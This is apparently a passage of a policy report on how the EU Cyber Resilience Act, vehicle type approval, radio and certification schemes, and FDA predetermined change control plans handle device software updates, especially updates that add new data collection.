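DIGITALEUROPE, the trade association for Europe's digital technology companies, had asked for simpler rules in *Developing guidelines for the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). It wanted them to work "without requiring extensive legal analysis for each update", and it wanted security updates alone to be exempt by default. The Commission largely granted the second request, but it still insists on judging updates case by case. That is hard to avoid if a login checkbox can matter more than a redesign of the whole interface, but it means two honest manufacturers could reach different conclusions about the same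 update.

### Radio sensing under the CRA

The hypothetical bulb from the start of this report shows how much depends on the original risk assessment. Suppose the maker sells it in the EU as an app-controlled lamp in 2028, after the CRA has begun to apply in full. In 2029 the maker releases firmware 2.0, which adds radio sensing. The bulbs send each detection to the maker's server, and the app shows a history of movement in the home.

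In the first version of the story, the original risk assessment says nothing about sensing. The maker goes through the four factors:

| Factor | What changes with firmware 2.0 |
| --- | --- |
| New threat vectors | A new flow of data to the server, and a new part of the app that can read the history |
| New attack scenarios | Someone who breaks into the owner's account can find out when the home is usually empty |
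| Likelihood of known attacks | Unclear: the login is no weaker, but burglars and stalkers have more reason to attack it |
| Impact of known attacks | A stolen password that used to let an intruder switch a lamp now reveals the household's movements |

The maker's server had always received data on when people switched the lamps on and off, which gave a rough idea of when they were at home. A record of movement reveals much more, since a lamp can simply be left on all day. At least two of the factors clearly point to an increased risk that the maker had not considered. The intended purpose has arguably also changed, from lighting a room to monitoring who is there as well. Firmware 2.0 is therefore very likely a substantial modification.

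The maker now has to add the movement history to its risk assessment and decide how to protect it. It might encrypt the records, delete them after a day and require a second proof of identity at login. It tests the sensing code, the new data flow and the new screen in the app, but it can reuse earlier results for, say, how the bulb verifies updates. Then it updates the technical file and signs a new declaration. The maker can release the update without involving an outside body or getting anyone's permission.

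In the second version, the maker thinks of sensing in 2027, before the bulb goes on sale. In its original risk assessment, it states that later firmware may detect people by radio, describes the danger of a stolen movement history, and specifies the same encryption, deletion and login check. In 2029 it releases the same firmware 2.0. The maker can rely on the foreseen-function exception, so the bulb is not a new product and its 2028 conformity assessment still stands.

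Both bulbs have the same firmware and safeguards, and both can detect a neighbour through the wall equally well. They differ only in when the maker assessed and reduced the risk. That difference is defensible on cybersecurity grounds, because a risk already assessed and reduced does not need assessing again on the day of release. But when someone bought the second bulb as a lamp, the maker already planned to turn it into a motion sensor, and the evidence of that plan was in a file the maker keeps for the authorities.

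### What a cybersecurity assessment leaves out

The law aims to ensure the cybersecurity of products with digital elements, according to Article 1, reproduced in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). In keeping with this aim, the four factors mostly cover what attackers, faults and accidents could do to a product or its data. They cover little of what a manufacturer could do by using its own product as it intends.

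If the CRA had applied to Vizio's tracking software, the update would probably have been a substantial modification, because it created a large new flow of data and gave the televisions a new function, measuring audiences. Vizio would then have had to reassess its televisions, but the assessment would have been mainly about whether outsiders could intercept the viewing data or break into the servers. A tracking system with excellent encryption could do well on both counts even if the televisions' owners had no idea it existed.

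One of the essential requirements comes closer to privacy. Annex I limits a product to processing data that is adequate, relevant and necessary for its intended purpose. A lamp that records conversations would break this rule however well it protected the recordings. However, the maker defines the intended purpose. If it adds "audience measurement" to the purpose of a television, viewing data becomes necessary. The rule is still worth having because a maker states the purpose partly in its instructions and sales materials, so it would have to disclose the tracking in writing somewhere customers might see it. Data protection law determines whether the tracking is lawful.

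The limits are even clearer if the bulb sends no data to the server. If it detects movement, turns on the light and immediately deletes what it detected, an attacker has little to steal, and the four factors may show hardly any new risk. The change of purpose could still make the update a substantial modification, but the maker could argue that the bulb remains a lamp and has only gained a more convenient switch. None of the four factors covers whether the people in range know about the sensing or agree to it.

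The CRA covers more of the services behind a device than the Radio Equipment Directive does. It treats a maker's remote data processing as part of the product if the product could not perform one of its functions without it. The earlier example was a server program that works out a household's sleeping hours from when the lamps go on and off. If the maker offers the results to the owner as a sleep report in the app, the program supports a function of the product and probably falls under the CRA. If the maker only sells the results to advertisers, the CRA probably does not cover the program, because the bulb loses no function without it. The CRA would not have covered Vizio's later services for advertisers for the same reason.

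### The maker as its own examiner

The maker decides whether an update is a substantial modification and, if it is, usually carries out the new assessment too. Under the CRA, makers can always assess their own products in the default category, which covers everything not on two lists of more sensitive products. Among the listed products, makers can assess some "important" ones, such as antivirus software, only if they apply recognised standards. An outside body must assess other important products and "critical" ones.

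An ordinary smart lamp would be in the default category, and adding radio sensing probably would not change that. According to the draft, a product's category depends on its core functionality, meaning the main features it needs to serve its purpose. Extra functions do not affect the category, so a lamp that also sends burglar alerts would still be classified as a lamp. The maker may not misrepresent the core functionality to escape a stricter procedure, and the Commission mentions contradictions between advertising and technical documentation as a sign of misrepresentation. An authority might therefore object if the maker started selling the same bulb as an alarm system.

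In one respect the CRA requires less outside scrutiny than the rules it replaces. The Radio Equipment Directive lets makers assess their own privacy safeguards only if they apply harmonised standards, but the maker of a lamp in the CRA's default category can assess itself with or without them. This matters because the standards are late. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), the Commission had not yet cited any harmonised standards for the CRA in the EU's Official Journal when it published its final guidance. A maker without a recognised standard to follow has to decide for itself what level of security is appropriate.

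The foreseen-function exception also creates an incentive for makers to list every function they might conceivably add, starting with anything the device's sensors and radios make possible, so that they can avoid future reassessments. The draft partly limits this by requiring the maker to have described and assessed the risks of each function and provided measures to reduce them. Those measures and the assumptions behind them must still be valid when the update comes out, so an analysis from 2028 may be of little use for a function that appears in 2034. The function must also fit the product's original intended purpose. If the instructions, packaging and advertising describe only a lamp, an authority could reasonably argue that sensing was never part of that purpose, even if the risk assessment covers it.

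An authority can make these arguments only if it looks at the file. A competent engineer could write a credible page on radio sensing in an afternoon, and a company with many products could reuse it for all of them. The exception therefore encourages manufacturers to plan ahead, which is good for security, but it also encourages them to produce paperwork just to protect themselves, and it is hard for outsiders to tell the difference.

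### Devices already in people's homes

It is also uncertain how the CRA applies to a device that has already been sold. The consequences of a substantial modification follow when someone makes the modified product available on the market, which means supplying it for distribution or use. EU product law applies this to each individual item, not to the model. The maker supplied the owner's bulb in 2028, and when it sends firmware 2.0 in 2029, it supplies software but the bulb does not change hands. On a strict reading, nobody has placed that bulb on the market a second time, so it needs no new assessment even if the update transforms it.

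Under the Commission's draft, a substantially modified version of software that people download separately counts as newly placed on the market. But the draft states that this explanation does not apply to software combined with hardware. IBF Solutions' *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), from a company that advises machine makers, reports the same restriction in the final text. A connected lamp combines software with hardware, so the explanation does not cover it.

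Other parts of the draft imply that an update to a sold device can count as a substantial modification. In one example, a phone maker releases "substantially modified versions of the operating system" for phones that people already own. Makers of products from before December 2027 should also be able to show an authority, on request, that later updates are not substantial modifications, which would be pointless if an update to a sold device could never be one. The Commission evidently believes that the CRA covers these updates, and a law about products that change throughout their lives would make little sense otherwise. A court could still take the strict reading.

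Whether a maker has to reassess devices it has already sold matters most for models it no longer sells. If a bulb is still on sale, each new unit with firmware 2.0 is a new product, and the maker has to show that it complies. That assessment will in effect also cover older bulbs with the same software. With a discontinued model, the maker has no new units to assess and has a legal argument for not reassessing the old ones.

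VDW has a different argument, which would exempt original manufacturers altogether. Under Article 22 of the CRA, a person "other than the manufacturer, the importer or the distributor" who substantially modifies a product counts as its manufacturer. The equivalent article in the EU's Machinery Regulation does not contain these words. VDW concludes that lawmakers deliberately spared original manufacturers the consequences of a substantial modification. It adds that this leaves no gap, because manufacturers have duties throughout the support period anyway. It also fears that without this exemption, a manufacturer that modernised an old machine would have to bring it up to current standards under every other applicable product law, and that customers would buy new machines from outside Europe instead.

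The practical worry is understandable, but the legal argument is weak. Article 22 exists to give other modifiers the status of manufacturer, which the original manufacturer already has. VDW's reading would also mean that the rule rarely applied to consumer devices, since the company that updates a lamp or television is nearly always the one that made it. The Commission's draft took the opposite position, that a product substantially modified by its original manufacturer counts as newly placed on the market. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the final version adds passages on how the position of other modifiers differs from that of the original manufacturer.

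### Products sold before 11 December 2027

Most connected devices in use when the CRA takes full effect will be older than the rules. Apart from the reporting duties, the CRA applies to them only if they undergo a substantial modification on or after 11 December 2027. The draft and final guidance differ on this point in an important way.

Under the March draft, the maker of a substantially modified older product had to comply with the CRA "in its entirety". If a bulb from 2026 gained radio sensing in 2028, the maker would have had to assess the whole bulb, including its default settings, login and update mechanism. According to Orrick, the final guidance does not require the maker to bring the entire product into compliance. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, states in its response, *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026), that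 only the substantially modified part has to comply.

The Coalition had asked for this change during the April consultation because it was concerned that a security update to an old product could trigger obligations for the whole product. A maker might well then leave the vulnerability unfixed, which would be a perverse result for a cybersecurity law. But the final rule, as Orrick describes it, covers substantial modifications in general, so a maker that adds a motion sensor to an old lamp gets the same relief as one that repairs a dangerous flaw. The CRA distinguishes between security and feature updates elsewhere, in a provision on delivering them separately where technically feasible, and the Commission could have limited the relief to security updates.

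Owners of older devices have less reason to welcome the change. The sensing code in the 2026 bulb may have no flaws, but the movement history is only as safe as the login that protects it, and the maker designed that login before the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) applied. Checking only the sensing code would miss the login, which is the weakness a burglar is most likely to use.

The final guidance contains a possible safeguard. IBF Solutions explains that a maker can limit its obligations to the modified components and functions if the change does not harm the whole system's cybersecurity and is clearly separable from the rest. Adding a movement history behind an old login arguably fails the first condition, and the maker would then have to examine the login as well. A bulb that senses movement but keeps no record would probably pass. The maker makes this judgement first, as it does when classifying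 the update, and an authority sees the judgement only if the authority asks for it.

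## The view that an authority or certifier should approve an update before release

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the maker decides whether an update is significant, and usually nobody else reviews the update before it reaches the device. Under a stricter arrangement, an authority or certification body would approve the product in its current form, and the maker would need an extension or a fresh approval before releasing software that changes what the approval covers.

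Approval systems like this already exist for cars, radios, login devices and contactless chips. Each protects a few properties, such as braking or radio emissions, and none covers everything a consumer device might do.

### The case for outside approval

When the properties that an authority approved depended mostly on hardware, a car largely stayed as approved after it left the factory. Software now sets engine power and assists with steering and braking. If the maker can replace that software without telling anyone, the certificate may no longer describe the car accurately.

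*Over the air overhaul*, by the large German testing company TÜV SÜD, gives the example of a truck on a building site. The fleet manager books more engine power for the rough ground and returns to the factory setting once the truck is back on the road. An authority that tested only the factory setting knows little about the higher-power one. TÜV SÜD argues that carmakers cannot fully use such functions until someone establishes suitable approval procedures. *Sicherheit & Umweltschutz im Straßenverkehr* (2024), a policy sheet from the testing companies' association TÜV-Verband, calls for standard procedures that would let independent third parties inspect a vehicle at any time. *Gleichberechtigter Zugang zum vernetzten Fahrzeug* (2021), a position paper from the German motor trade association Kfzgewerbe, argues that vehicle software should be open to checks throughout a car's life and not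 just at periodic inspections.

The best argument for approving data collection before release is that an authority that acts only afterward is too late to protect data already shared. A company that has gathered viewing records for 21 months can delete its own copies, but it can't take back what it has supplied to clients. An independent tester also has no launch date to meet, and might catch things the maker missed, such as the unrequested recordings that some owners of Meta's glasses reported.

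Testing companies would be paid for the extra tests, and the motor trade wants access to cars' software for its own business. These interests don't make them wrong, but they are a reason to look closely at how existing systems work. The approval authorities make more modest claims. *Software updates*, from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, describes a careful assessment before approval but leaves the maker responsible for the vehicle's digital functions throughout its life.

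### Cars under UN Regulation 156

The most developed system is *UN Regulation No. 156*, which the EU published in its Official Journal in 2021. It applies to cars, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles that permit software updates. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, says in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the regulation has covered all new vehicle types in the EU's main approval scheme since July 2024. Makers that update a vehicle's approved characteristics after registration had to comply from July 2022.

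The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The maker sets up a software update management system, which is a set of procedures and records. An approval authority assesses it and issues a certificate for up to three years. The Vehicle Certification Agency calls this approach audit-based and conducts interviews as part of it.
2. The maker applies for approval of a vehicle type. The authority, or a testing organisation working for it, tests a vehicle to see whether the maker has really put its documented measures in place.
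3. The maker assigns an identification number to the software behind an approval. GlobalAutoRegs' *RE3* gives the example of RX79SWIN, for the software relevant to UN Regulation 79 on steering. A register lists the software versions behind each number, along with hashes or similar data for checking that the files are intact.
4. Before each update, the maker records whether it will affect an approved system. It also records whether the update will add, alter or enable a function that was absent or switched off at approval, and considers whether the old test results still cover the vehicle.
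5. If the approval is unaffected, the maker keeps the record and releases the update. Otherwise it notifies the authority, which can accept that the vehicle still complies or demand a new test report. The authority then confirms, extends or refuses the approval.
6. If the change leads to an extension or a new approval, the maker changes the identification number. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port.

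If an update makes a car's lane-keeping system steer more strongly, the maker has to consider whether the steering test results are still valid, and may need an extension of the steering approval. An update that adds a game to the dashboard screen probably stops at step 5, where the maker records it in its files.

The identification number changes only when new software leads to an extension or a new approval. It is easily misread as a version number, but two cars with the same number may run different code. An inspector who reads the expected number learns that the maker saw no need for a new approval. To find out whether the car is running the registered software, someone has to check its files against the register.

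The regulation is stricter than the rules for consumer devices in one respect. It defines updates to include changes to configuration parameters, and step 4 covers functions that the maker merely enables. Switching on a dormant microphone by changing a setting, as the maker of the hypothetical bulb did, would therefore have to appear in the records.

The main weakness is that the maker still decides at step 4 whether the authority needs to know. India has a similar standard, and *Interpretation Manual AIS 190 SUMS* (2024), from the Indian vehicle testing centre ICAT, explains how to check that decision. Under the manual, which draws on a UN document and Japanese manuals, the test agency periodically audits a sample of the maker's change records, particularly those for updates the maker chose not to report. Those are the right records to sample, because the authority has no other record of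 an update that the maker wrongly decided was irrelevant. But sampling is better at finding repeated mistakes than isolated ones. If a maker has misjudged one update out of 200 and an auditor picks 20 at random, the chance of finding it is 10%.

### Cars already on the road, and other limits

Type approval law was written for new vehicles, while registration law governs those already in use. According to Stellantis slides by Zastrow (2021), a carmaker could send approval-relevant updates to registered cars only if it had an extended or new approval, the relevant regulations included identification numbers, and national laws allowed such updates. In Autoflotte's *Was als Auto-Update erlaubt ist* (2022), a TÜV SÜD expert explains that an independent body usually checked a new software version as part of type testing, but installing it on cars in use depended on each EU country's rules. The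 Cyber Resilience Act leaves similar uncertainty about updating lamps and televisions already in people's homes.

The UN's working groups have been closing this gap slowly. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* describes an amended version of the regulation that requires an identification number for every approval the maker assesses when it updates registered vehicles. Systems the maker doesn't plan to update are exempt. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the experts were still discussing in May 2026 how to number approvals for software updates and how to apply the scheme to individual components.

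Countries don't fully trust each other's audits. When mutual recognition came up in September 2025, several delegations opposed automatic acceptance of another country's certificate for an update management system, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Industry representatives thought mutual recognition could help in some situations. The delegations' reluctance makes sense, because an audit of a company's procedures depends heavily on the auditor, more than a measurement of braking distance does.

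Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, says in its *Leitfaden Software Defined Vehicle* (2025) that existing type-approval rules are reaching their limits with cars whose functions depend mainly on software. It wants to adapt the rules and introduce a digital vehicle file. In 2023, TÜV SÜD and several technology companies presented a digital system for approving updates to such vehicles over the mobile network, according to PresseBox.

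Even a thorough procedure depends on the authority's judgement. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them. The company wrote an update to fix this, and Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approved it. With the new software, one important part of the exhaust treatment worked fully only when the outside temperature was between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius. In July 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a function of this kind was in principle a prohibited defeat device. Prior approval didn't prevent the problem, even though the update was meant to fix a notorious fault and was under close public attention.

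A much narrower system, for the tachographs that record how long lorry drivers spend at the wheel, ties approval directly to the software version. *Mandatory security software updates*, a table from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, lists vulnerable tachograph software that owners must replace. For each model it gives the old version, the new version, the type approval after the update and the deadline. Here the approval papers match the installed code. This is manageable for a specialised device with few makers, but it would be much harder for every lamp and speaker on the market.

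### China's filing rules

China requires carmakers to tell the government about far more updates. A notice of April 2022 from a centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology introduced filing for the maker's update capability, the vehicle models and each update campaign. What happens next depends on the update:

- If it doesn't change technical performance in safety, energy use, environmental protection or theft prevention, the maker can release it after filing.
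- If it does, the maker has to submit evidence that the car still complies. A change to the car's registered technical parameters also requires an amendment to the product's approval before the update.
- If it involves automated driving at level 3 or above, where the car drives itself under certain conditions, the ministry has to approve the update.

In February 2025 the ministry and China's market regulator tightened these rules and banned makers from using updates to conceal defects or avoid recalls. A mandatory national standard for vehicle software updates, GB 44496-2024, took effect in January 2026.

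The government would therefore have a record of a new cabin-recording function even if the maker considered it irrelevant to safety. Under UN Regulation 156, the maker would keep that record, and an auditor could find it there. But filing doesn't mean that an official examines the function, and the categories of safety, energy use, environment and theft include no separate one for privacy.

### The US classes of permissive change

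US radio rules apply the same logic, but only to a device's radio emissions. Class I permissive changes, described earlier, need no filing. A router update that strengthens unwanted emissions but keeps them within legal limits is a Class II change, so the certificate holder has to submit test results.

According to the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026), the holder may not market equipment with a Class II change until it receives an acknowledgement that the change is acceptable. The holder must also state whether the rules bar the device from authorization, a question that mostly concerns suppliers the US government regards as a security threat. For Class III changes, which concern software-defined radios, the holder must wait for the acknowledgement before loading the software.

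For an ordinary update, the maker's engineers decide that the radio behaves as before, and the maker releases the software without notifying the FCC. The FCC can check only afterwards, for instance by testing a device that causes interference. This is efficient because someone with the right receiver can measure the interference and show that a router transmits too strongly, whatever its maker wrote in its files.

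This system is poorly suited to radio sensing. The maker of the hypothetical bulb could add sensing without a filing because the signals stayed the same. If it later had the bulbs transmit more often to track movement more accurately, and that made the reported radio characteristics worse, it would need a Class II filing. The test results would cover the strength and spread of the signal, and the outcome would not depend on whether the bulbs were recording when people came home.

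### Login devices and contactless chips

Private certification schemes have more freedom to set their own rules. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes passwordless login, certifies authenticators. These are devices or software that prove who is logging in, such as a security key that plugs into a laptop.

After changing a certified authenticator, the vendor fills in an impact analysis report. The change might be a patch, a new feature or even a clarification in the instructions. FIDO's security secretariat reviews the report and assigns the change to one of three classes:

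| Class | Typical change | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-interfering | A bug fix unrelated to security, or a new product name | An addendum to the certificate |
| Minor | A new feature that interacts with the protected part | A review of the differences, then an addendum |
| Major | A different cryptographic algorithm | A full review that reuses old results where possible, then a new certificate |

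The vendor must submit its own conformance test results in all three cases. Minor and major changes also require interoperability testing to show that the authenticator still works with other companies' products. At FIDO's lowest security level, the secretariat reviews the vendor's answers to a security questionnaire. At higher levels, an accredited laboratory reviews the answers and runs tests.

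Unlike the car and radio rules, FIDO's rules have someone other than the maker classify the change. The secretariat still relies on the vendor's description, but the vendor can't decide on its own that an update is "irrelevant". FIDO may also treat several minor changes in one update as a major one, which makes it harder to pass off a large change as a collection of small ones.

The NFC Forum certifies the short-range radio that phones use for contactless payments. It used to require a new certification for operating-system updates, even if they didn't affect that radio. In March 2025 it introduced a shorter process (NFC Forum, 2025). The maker completes a form about the new version, describes every change to the relevant software, lists the test cases these changes affect, and signs a statement that the hardware is the same. The device keeps its hardware results and needs new tests only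 for the affected cases. If nothing related to NFC has changed, the maker completes the paperwork without sending the phone to a laboratory.

Accepting a maker's signed statement is a sensible way to save money in a scheme that checks whether a phone works at a payment terminal. A maker that wrongly signs the statement will soon hear from customers whose payments fail. New data collection produces no such complaints, because the device works as well as before. A similar shortcut for privacy would therefore need a stronger check on what makers sign.

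### What the systems would notice

Suppose an update makes a device record what its owners do and send the records to the maker, but changes nothing else about the device.

| System | Who first classifies the change | Does new data collection by itself trigger an outside review? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UN Regulation 156 | The maker, subject to audits | Usually not, though the maker has to record new functions |
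| US radio rules | The maker | No |
| FIDO certification | The security secretariat | The secretariat sees it if the vendor reports it, but looks only at login security |
| NFC Forum certification | The maker | No |

The car regulation comes closest to covering an update like Vizio's. The maker must record new functions and be able to tell the vehicle's user, before an update runs, what it is for and how it changes vehicle functions. Vizio's first pop-up, which announced "Smart Interactivity" without mentioning viewing data, probably would not have met that standard. But a maker could argue that sending more data to its servers doesn't change a vehicle function, and even after reading the record, an authority has no ground to refuse approval if every approved system still complies.

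Lawmakers can make a limit on data part of what the authority approves, as the EU has done for cars. Its General Safety Regulation of 2019 requires new cars to warn drowsy or distracted drivers. The warning systems may not keep more data than they need for that purpose or share any data with third parties. If an update let the driver-facing camera save images for an insurer, it would violate a requirement for the car's approval, and the maker would have to treat it like a change to the brakes. No approval for a television or a lamp contains such a limit.

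FIDO's rules also work for some changes in how a product handles data. An update that sent fingerprint records out of a security key would very likely count as a major change, since the certificate exists to protect such secrets. But changes to features outside the certified part of a product typically count as non-interfering. An update could make a phone with a certified fingerprint login start tracking which films its owner watches, and the certificate would remain valid because the login would be as secure as before.

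### India's proposal for phones

A proposal in India would have let a government body test whole updates. *India proposes forcing smartphone makers to give source code in security overhaul*, a Reuters report by Kalra and Vengattil published on 12 January 2026, describes a package of 83 security standards. Phone makers would have to inform the National Centre for Communication Security, part of India's telecommunications department, about major updates and security patches before releasing them, and the centre would have the right to test them. Other standards would allow Indian laboratories to review phones' source code.

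MAIT, an industry group whose members include Apple and Samsung, told the government that seeking approval for updates was "impractical" because makers need to issue them promptly. It also said that no major country required source-code review. The documents described notification and a right to test, which is less than requiring makers to wait for approval. A maker might still wait if it expected the centre to object.

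The government's denial focused on source code. The IT ministry denied that it was proposing to force makers to share source code and make several software changes (Press Information Bureau, 2026). MAIT agreed, saying that a June 2025 government memorandum had overruled any earlier interpretation to the contrary (PTI, *No mandate from govt on source code sharing says MAIT*, 2026).

According to LexisNexis' *No demand for source code, say phone makers* (2026), the standards dated from 2023 and the government had never enforced them. The 2025 memorandum replaced the source-code passage with a requirement for an internal test report that summarises the vulnerabilities found and contains no proprietary information. Reuters had apparently relied on the older text, as had the industry's own documents. But another report on LexisNexis confirms that the 2023 standard required that the government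 be notified of updates before users received them.

As of mid-January 2026, phones were entirely exempt from the certification scheme, so the notice rule had been written but applied to nobody. The IT ministry had taken over responsibility for phone security and was consulting makers on which standards were practical.

If India had enforced it, the centre would have been better placed than any of the bodies above to notice new data collection. It could have installed an update on a phone and compared what the phone sent before and after. It is less certain that the centre would have looked for this, since the package was mainly about fraud, malware and data breaches.

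A state agency that checked security patches before release would also often learn how to break into phones that didn't yet have the fix, because a patch often reveals the hole it closes. Only a month earlier, after objections about surveillance, India had withdrawn an order to install a state-run safety app on phones. People who worry about surveillance may not want the same government to see every patch in advance.

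### Locks that accept only approved software

Approval before release works only if unapproved software stays off the device. Article 3(3)(i) of the Radio Equipment Directive contains an optional software lock that would enforce this, but the Commission has never applied it to any category of equipment.

Software can control which channels a Wi-Fi router uses and how strongly it transmits. An owner who installs different firmware might, deliberately or not, make the router interfere with weather radar, even though the maker's version passed every test. A lock that blocks other firmware would keep the router running the software it was tested with.

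The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which campaigns for software that users may study and change, calls this the "Radio Lockdown Directive". It objects that the easiest way for a maker to comply is to build devices that accept only firmware it has signed. This would shut out projects such as OpenWrt, a free operating system that volunteers maintain for many companies' routers. It would also harm community networks that run on modified routers and small firms that sell devices with such software. An independent developer would have to demonstrate compliance for every model, which would be a heavy burden for a volunteer. The FSFE also argues that free firmware can keep a device secure after its maker has stopped supporting it.

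The directive's preamble partly anticipates this by warning against abusing software verification to prevent the use of independent parties' software. But a warning in a preamble doesn't oblige makers to keep devices open, and a maker that would rather sell a new router has little reason to make the effort.

Something similar happened in the US in 2015, when the FCC issued guidance asking makers that applied for authorization how they prevented the installation of third-party firmware. The guidance mentioned one such project, DD-WRT. After protests, the FCC said it wanted to protect only the radio settings. The router maker TP-Link nevertheless began restricting outside firmware on devices for the US market and cited the FCC's rules. In August 2016 TP-Link agreed to pay $200,000 because some of its routers could exceed power limits. In the settlement, it also agreed to work with open-source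 developers and chip makers so that customers could install other firmware. The episode supports the FSFE's prediction about how makers would react to a lock, but it also suggests a compromise in which the device protects only the radio settings and leaves the rest of the software open.

A lock would do little to stop the maker from adding new data collection through an update. Someone might in principle have to demonstrate that the updated device meets the directive's privacy requirement, but a maker that applies the harmonised standards can usually do this alone. It would then sign the update, and the device would accept it. A full lock would mainly constrain the owner, who could no longer replace firmware that sends out data about the household with a version that doesn't.

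## The view that a plan of future changes should be approved in advance

If an authority has to approve every important update, the maker waits each time, even when the update is of the same kind as earlier ones. A compromise is for the authority to approve planned changes in advance. The maker submits a description of these changes with its application for the product. Once both are approved, it can release any update that fits the description without applying again.

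The most developed version of this approach comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews many medical devices before sale and calls the plan a predetermined change control plan. *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from IMDRF, a forum of national medical device regulators, sets out common principles for these plans, although some countries may not accept them yet.

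Approving a plan in advance lets reviewers deal with a series of similar updates at once, and the maker knows before it starts work what result it has to achieve. But it makes the first application harder. IMDRF points out that some regulators have the same legal deadline whether or not an application includes a plan, so they have to examine more in the same time. A maker that doesn't want to delay its launch can submit the plan later, with its first application for a change.

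### Section 515C

A medical device maker normally needs a new application for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress created an exception by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (*§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code). The maker needs no new application if the change is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared.

The device must also be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker can't win approval for a flawed product by promising to repair it later.

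Makers bring many devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, known as the predicate. Section 515C also limits the comparison to the version of the predicate that the FDA reviewed, not one its maker has since changed under a plan. Otherwise, changes that the FDA had never seen in finished form could become the baseline for later products.

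The section applies to every type of medical device, as the FDA stressed in a webinar, but the only final guidance is for devices that use AI. That guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is a reissue of a text from December 2024. The guidance for all devices, the FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*, is still a draft, although the agency listed finishing it as a priority in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. The guidance isn't binding, but according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), an authorized plan becomes part of the device's official description, and the maker has to carry out updates exactly as specified.

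### The three parts of a plan

1. The **description of modifications** lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance that the changed device should reach. It also says how often to expect updates, whether software will make the changes automatically, and whether every device will get the same version.
2. The **modification protocol** explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change. For an AI model this includes which data the maker will use, when it will retrain the model, what counts as passing the tests and how users will learn about the update.
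3. The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change on its own and of all the changes together.

The FDA recommends linking every change in the first part to a specific test in the second. One of its examples is software that monitors the vital signs of intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. Its plan allows this if false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that the software detects, stays within a fixed margin of the original.

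Comparing each update with the original device matters because small losses can add up. Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points and each update loses 1.5 points of sensitivity. If the maker compared each update only with the version before it, all of them would pass, and after four updates the monitor would have lost 6 points. The second update would fail a comparison with the original device because the total loss would be 3 points.

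The FDA's examples, all hypothetical, also show where a plan stops:

| Device | Change inside the plan | Change outside the plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intensive care monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Running on more phones whose cameras meet a set minimum | Using a heat-sensing camera, or giving the analysis directly to patients |
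| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition, with the agreed tests | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

The ventilator example is the strictest. The manufacturer makes a change listed in the plan but can't follow the agreed test method, so it will probably still need to submit a new application.

In the monitor example, the maker retrains the model as planned and then notices that the new version can also predict emergencies. It must submit a new application because it wants to advertise this ability. A rule based on the maker's claims works fairly well in medicine, where a company usually wants doctors to know what its product can do. It would work badly for a television maker that preferred not to disclose what its software had learned to recognise.

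### The AirPods hearing aid

Apple's AirPods Pro earbuds are the clearest case of a regulator reviewing a new function before it reached consumer devices already in use. Apple released the second generation in September 2022, according to *Electroacoustic Verification Comparison of AirPods Pro 2nd and 3rd Generations*. They were headphones that nobody had reviewed as hearing aids. On 4 December 2023, Apple asked the FDA to authorize software that would make them work as hearing aids for adults with perceived mild to moderate hearing loss. The FDA (2024) authorized it 283 days later, on 12 September 2024. Apple said a software update would add the function to eligible earbuds within weeks, according to a Washington Post report quoted in KFF Health News' *Apple’s New AirPods Earbuds Win FDA Approval For Use As Hearing Aids*.

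The software adjusts the sound to the hearing levels stored on the owner's iPhone or iPad. Owners can get these levels from Apple's hearing test, which plays a series of tones and chooses each one based on earlier answers. Apple's *Hearing Health Features on AirPods Pro 2* (2024) describes how the test turns the responses into an audiogram, a chart of the quietest sounds a person can hear at different pitches. The owner can then adjust volume, tone and balance.

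An audiologist would normally do this fitting, so the main question for the FDA was whether people could do it themselves. Apple's study enrolled 118 people with perceived mild to moderate hearing loss at several US sites. One group fitted the earbuds themselves, and the other had a professional fit the same device. The main measure was a seven-question survey of how much the hearing aid helped, with up to five points per question. Self-fitting would pass if the self-fitted group scored no more than 3 points below the professionally fitted group.

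According to a copy of the results published by Innolitics, a medical software consultancy, the professionally fitted group scored 1.17 points higher on average (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 2.39). Self-fitting passed because the upper end of that interval is below the allowed margin of 3 points. Among participants who followed the study protocol, the difference was 1.23 points (0.01 to 2.46), so professional fitting may have been slightly better, but by less than the margin. The FDA also reported comparable results for amplification in the ear canal and for understanding speech in noise, and no device-related adverse events.

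Evidence from other hearing aids is consistent with this but weak. *Self-Fitting Versus Professional-Fitting Hearing Aids*, a meta-analysis of seven randomised trials with 1,092 participants, found practically no average difference in the benefit patients reported. Results varied so much between the trials that it rated the certainty of this finding as very low.

The FDA put the software in a new category, separate from the earbuds. Innolitics' *Hearing Aid Feature (HAF)* reproduces the definition, which covers software for use with "a compatible wearable hardware platform". This suits updates because the regulator can examine a new function without treating the earbuds as a new product. MedTech Dive noted that other companies could now use Apple's software as a predicate for hearing-aid software on existing products.

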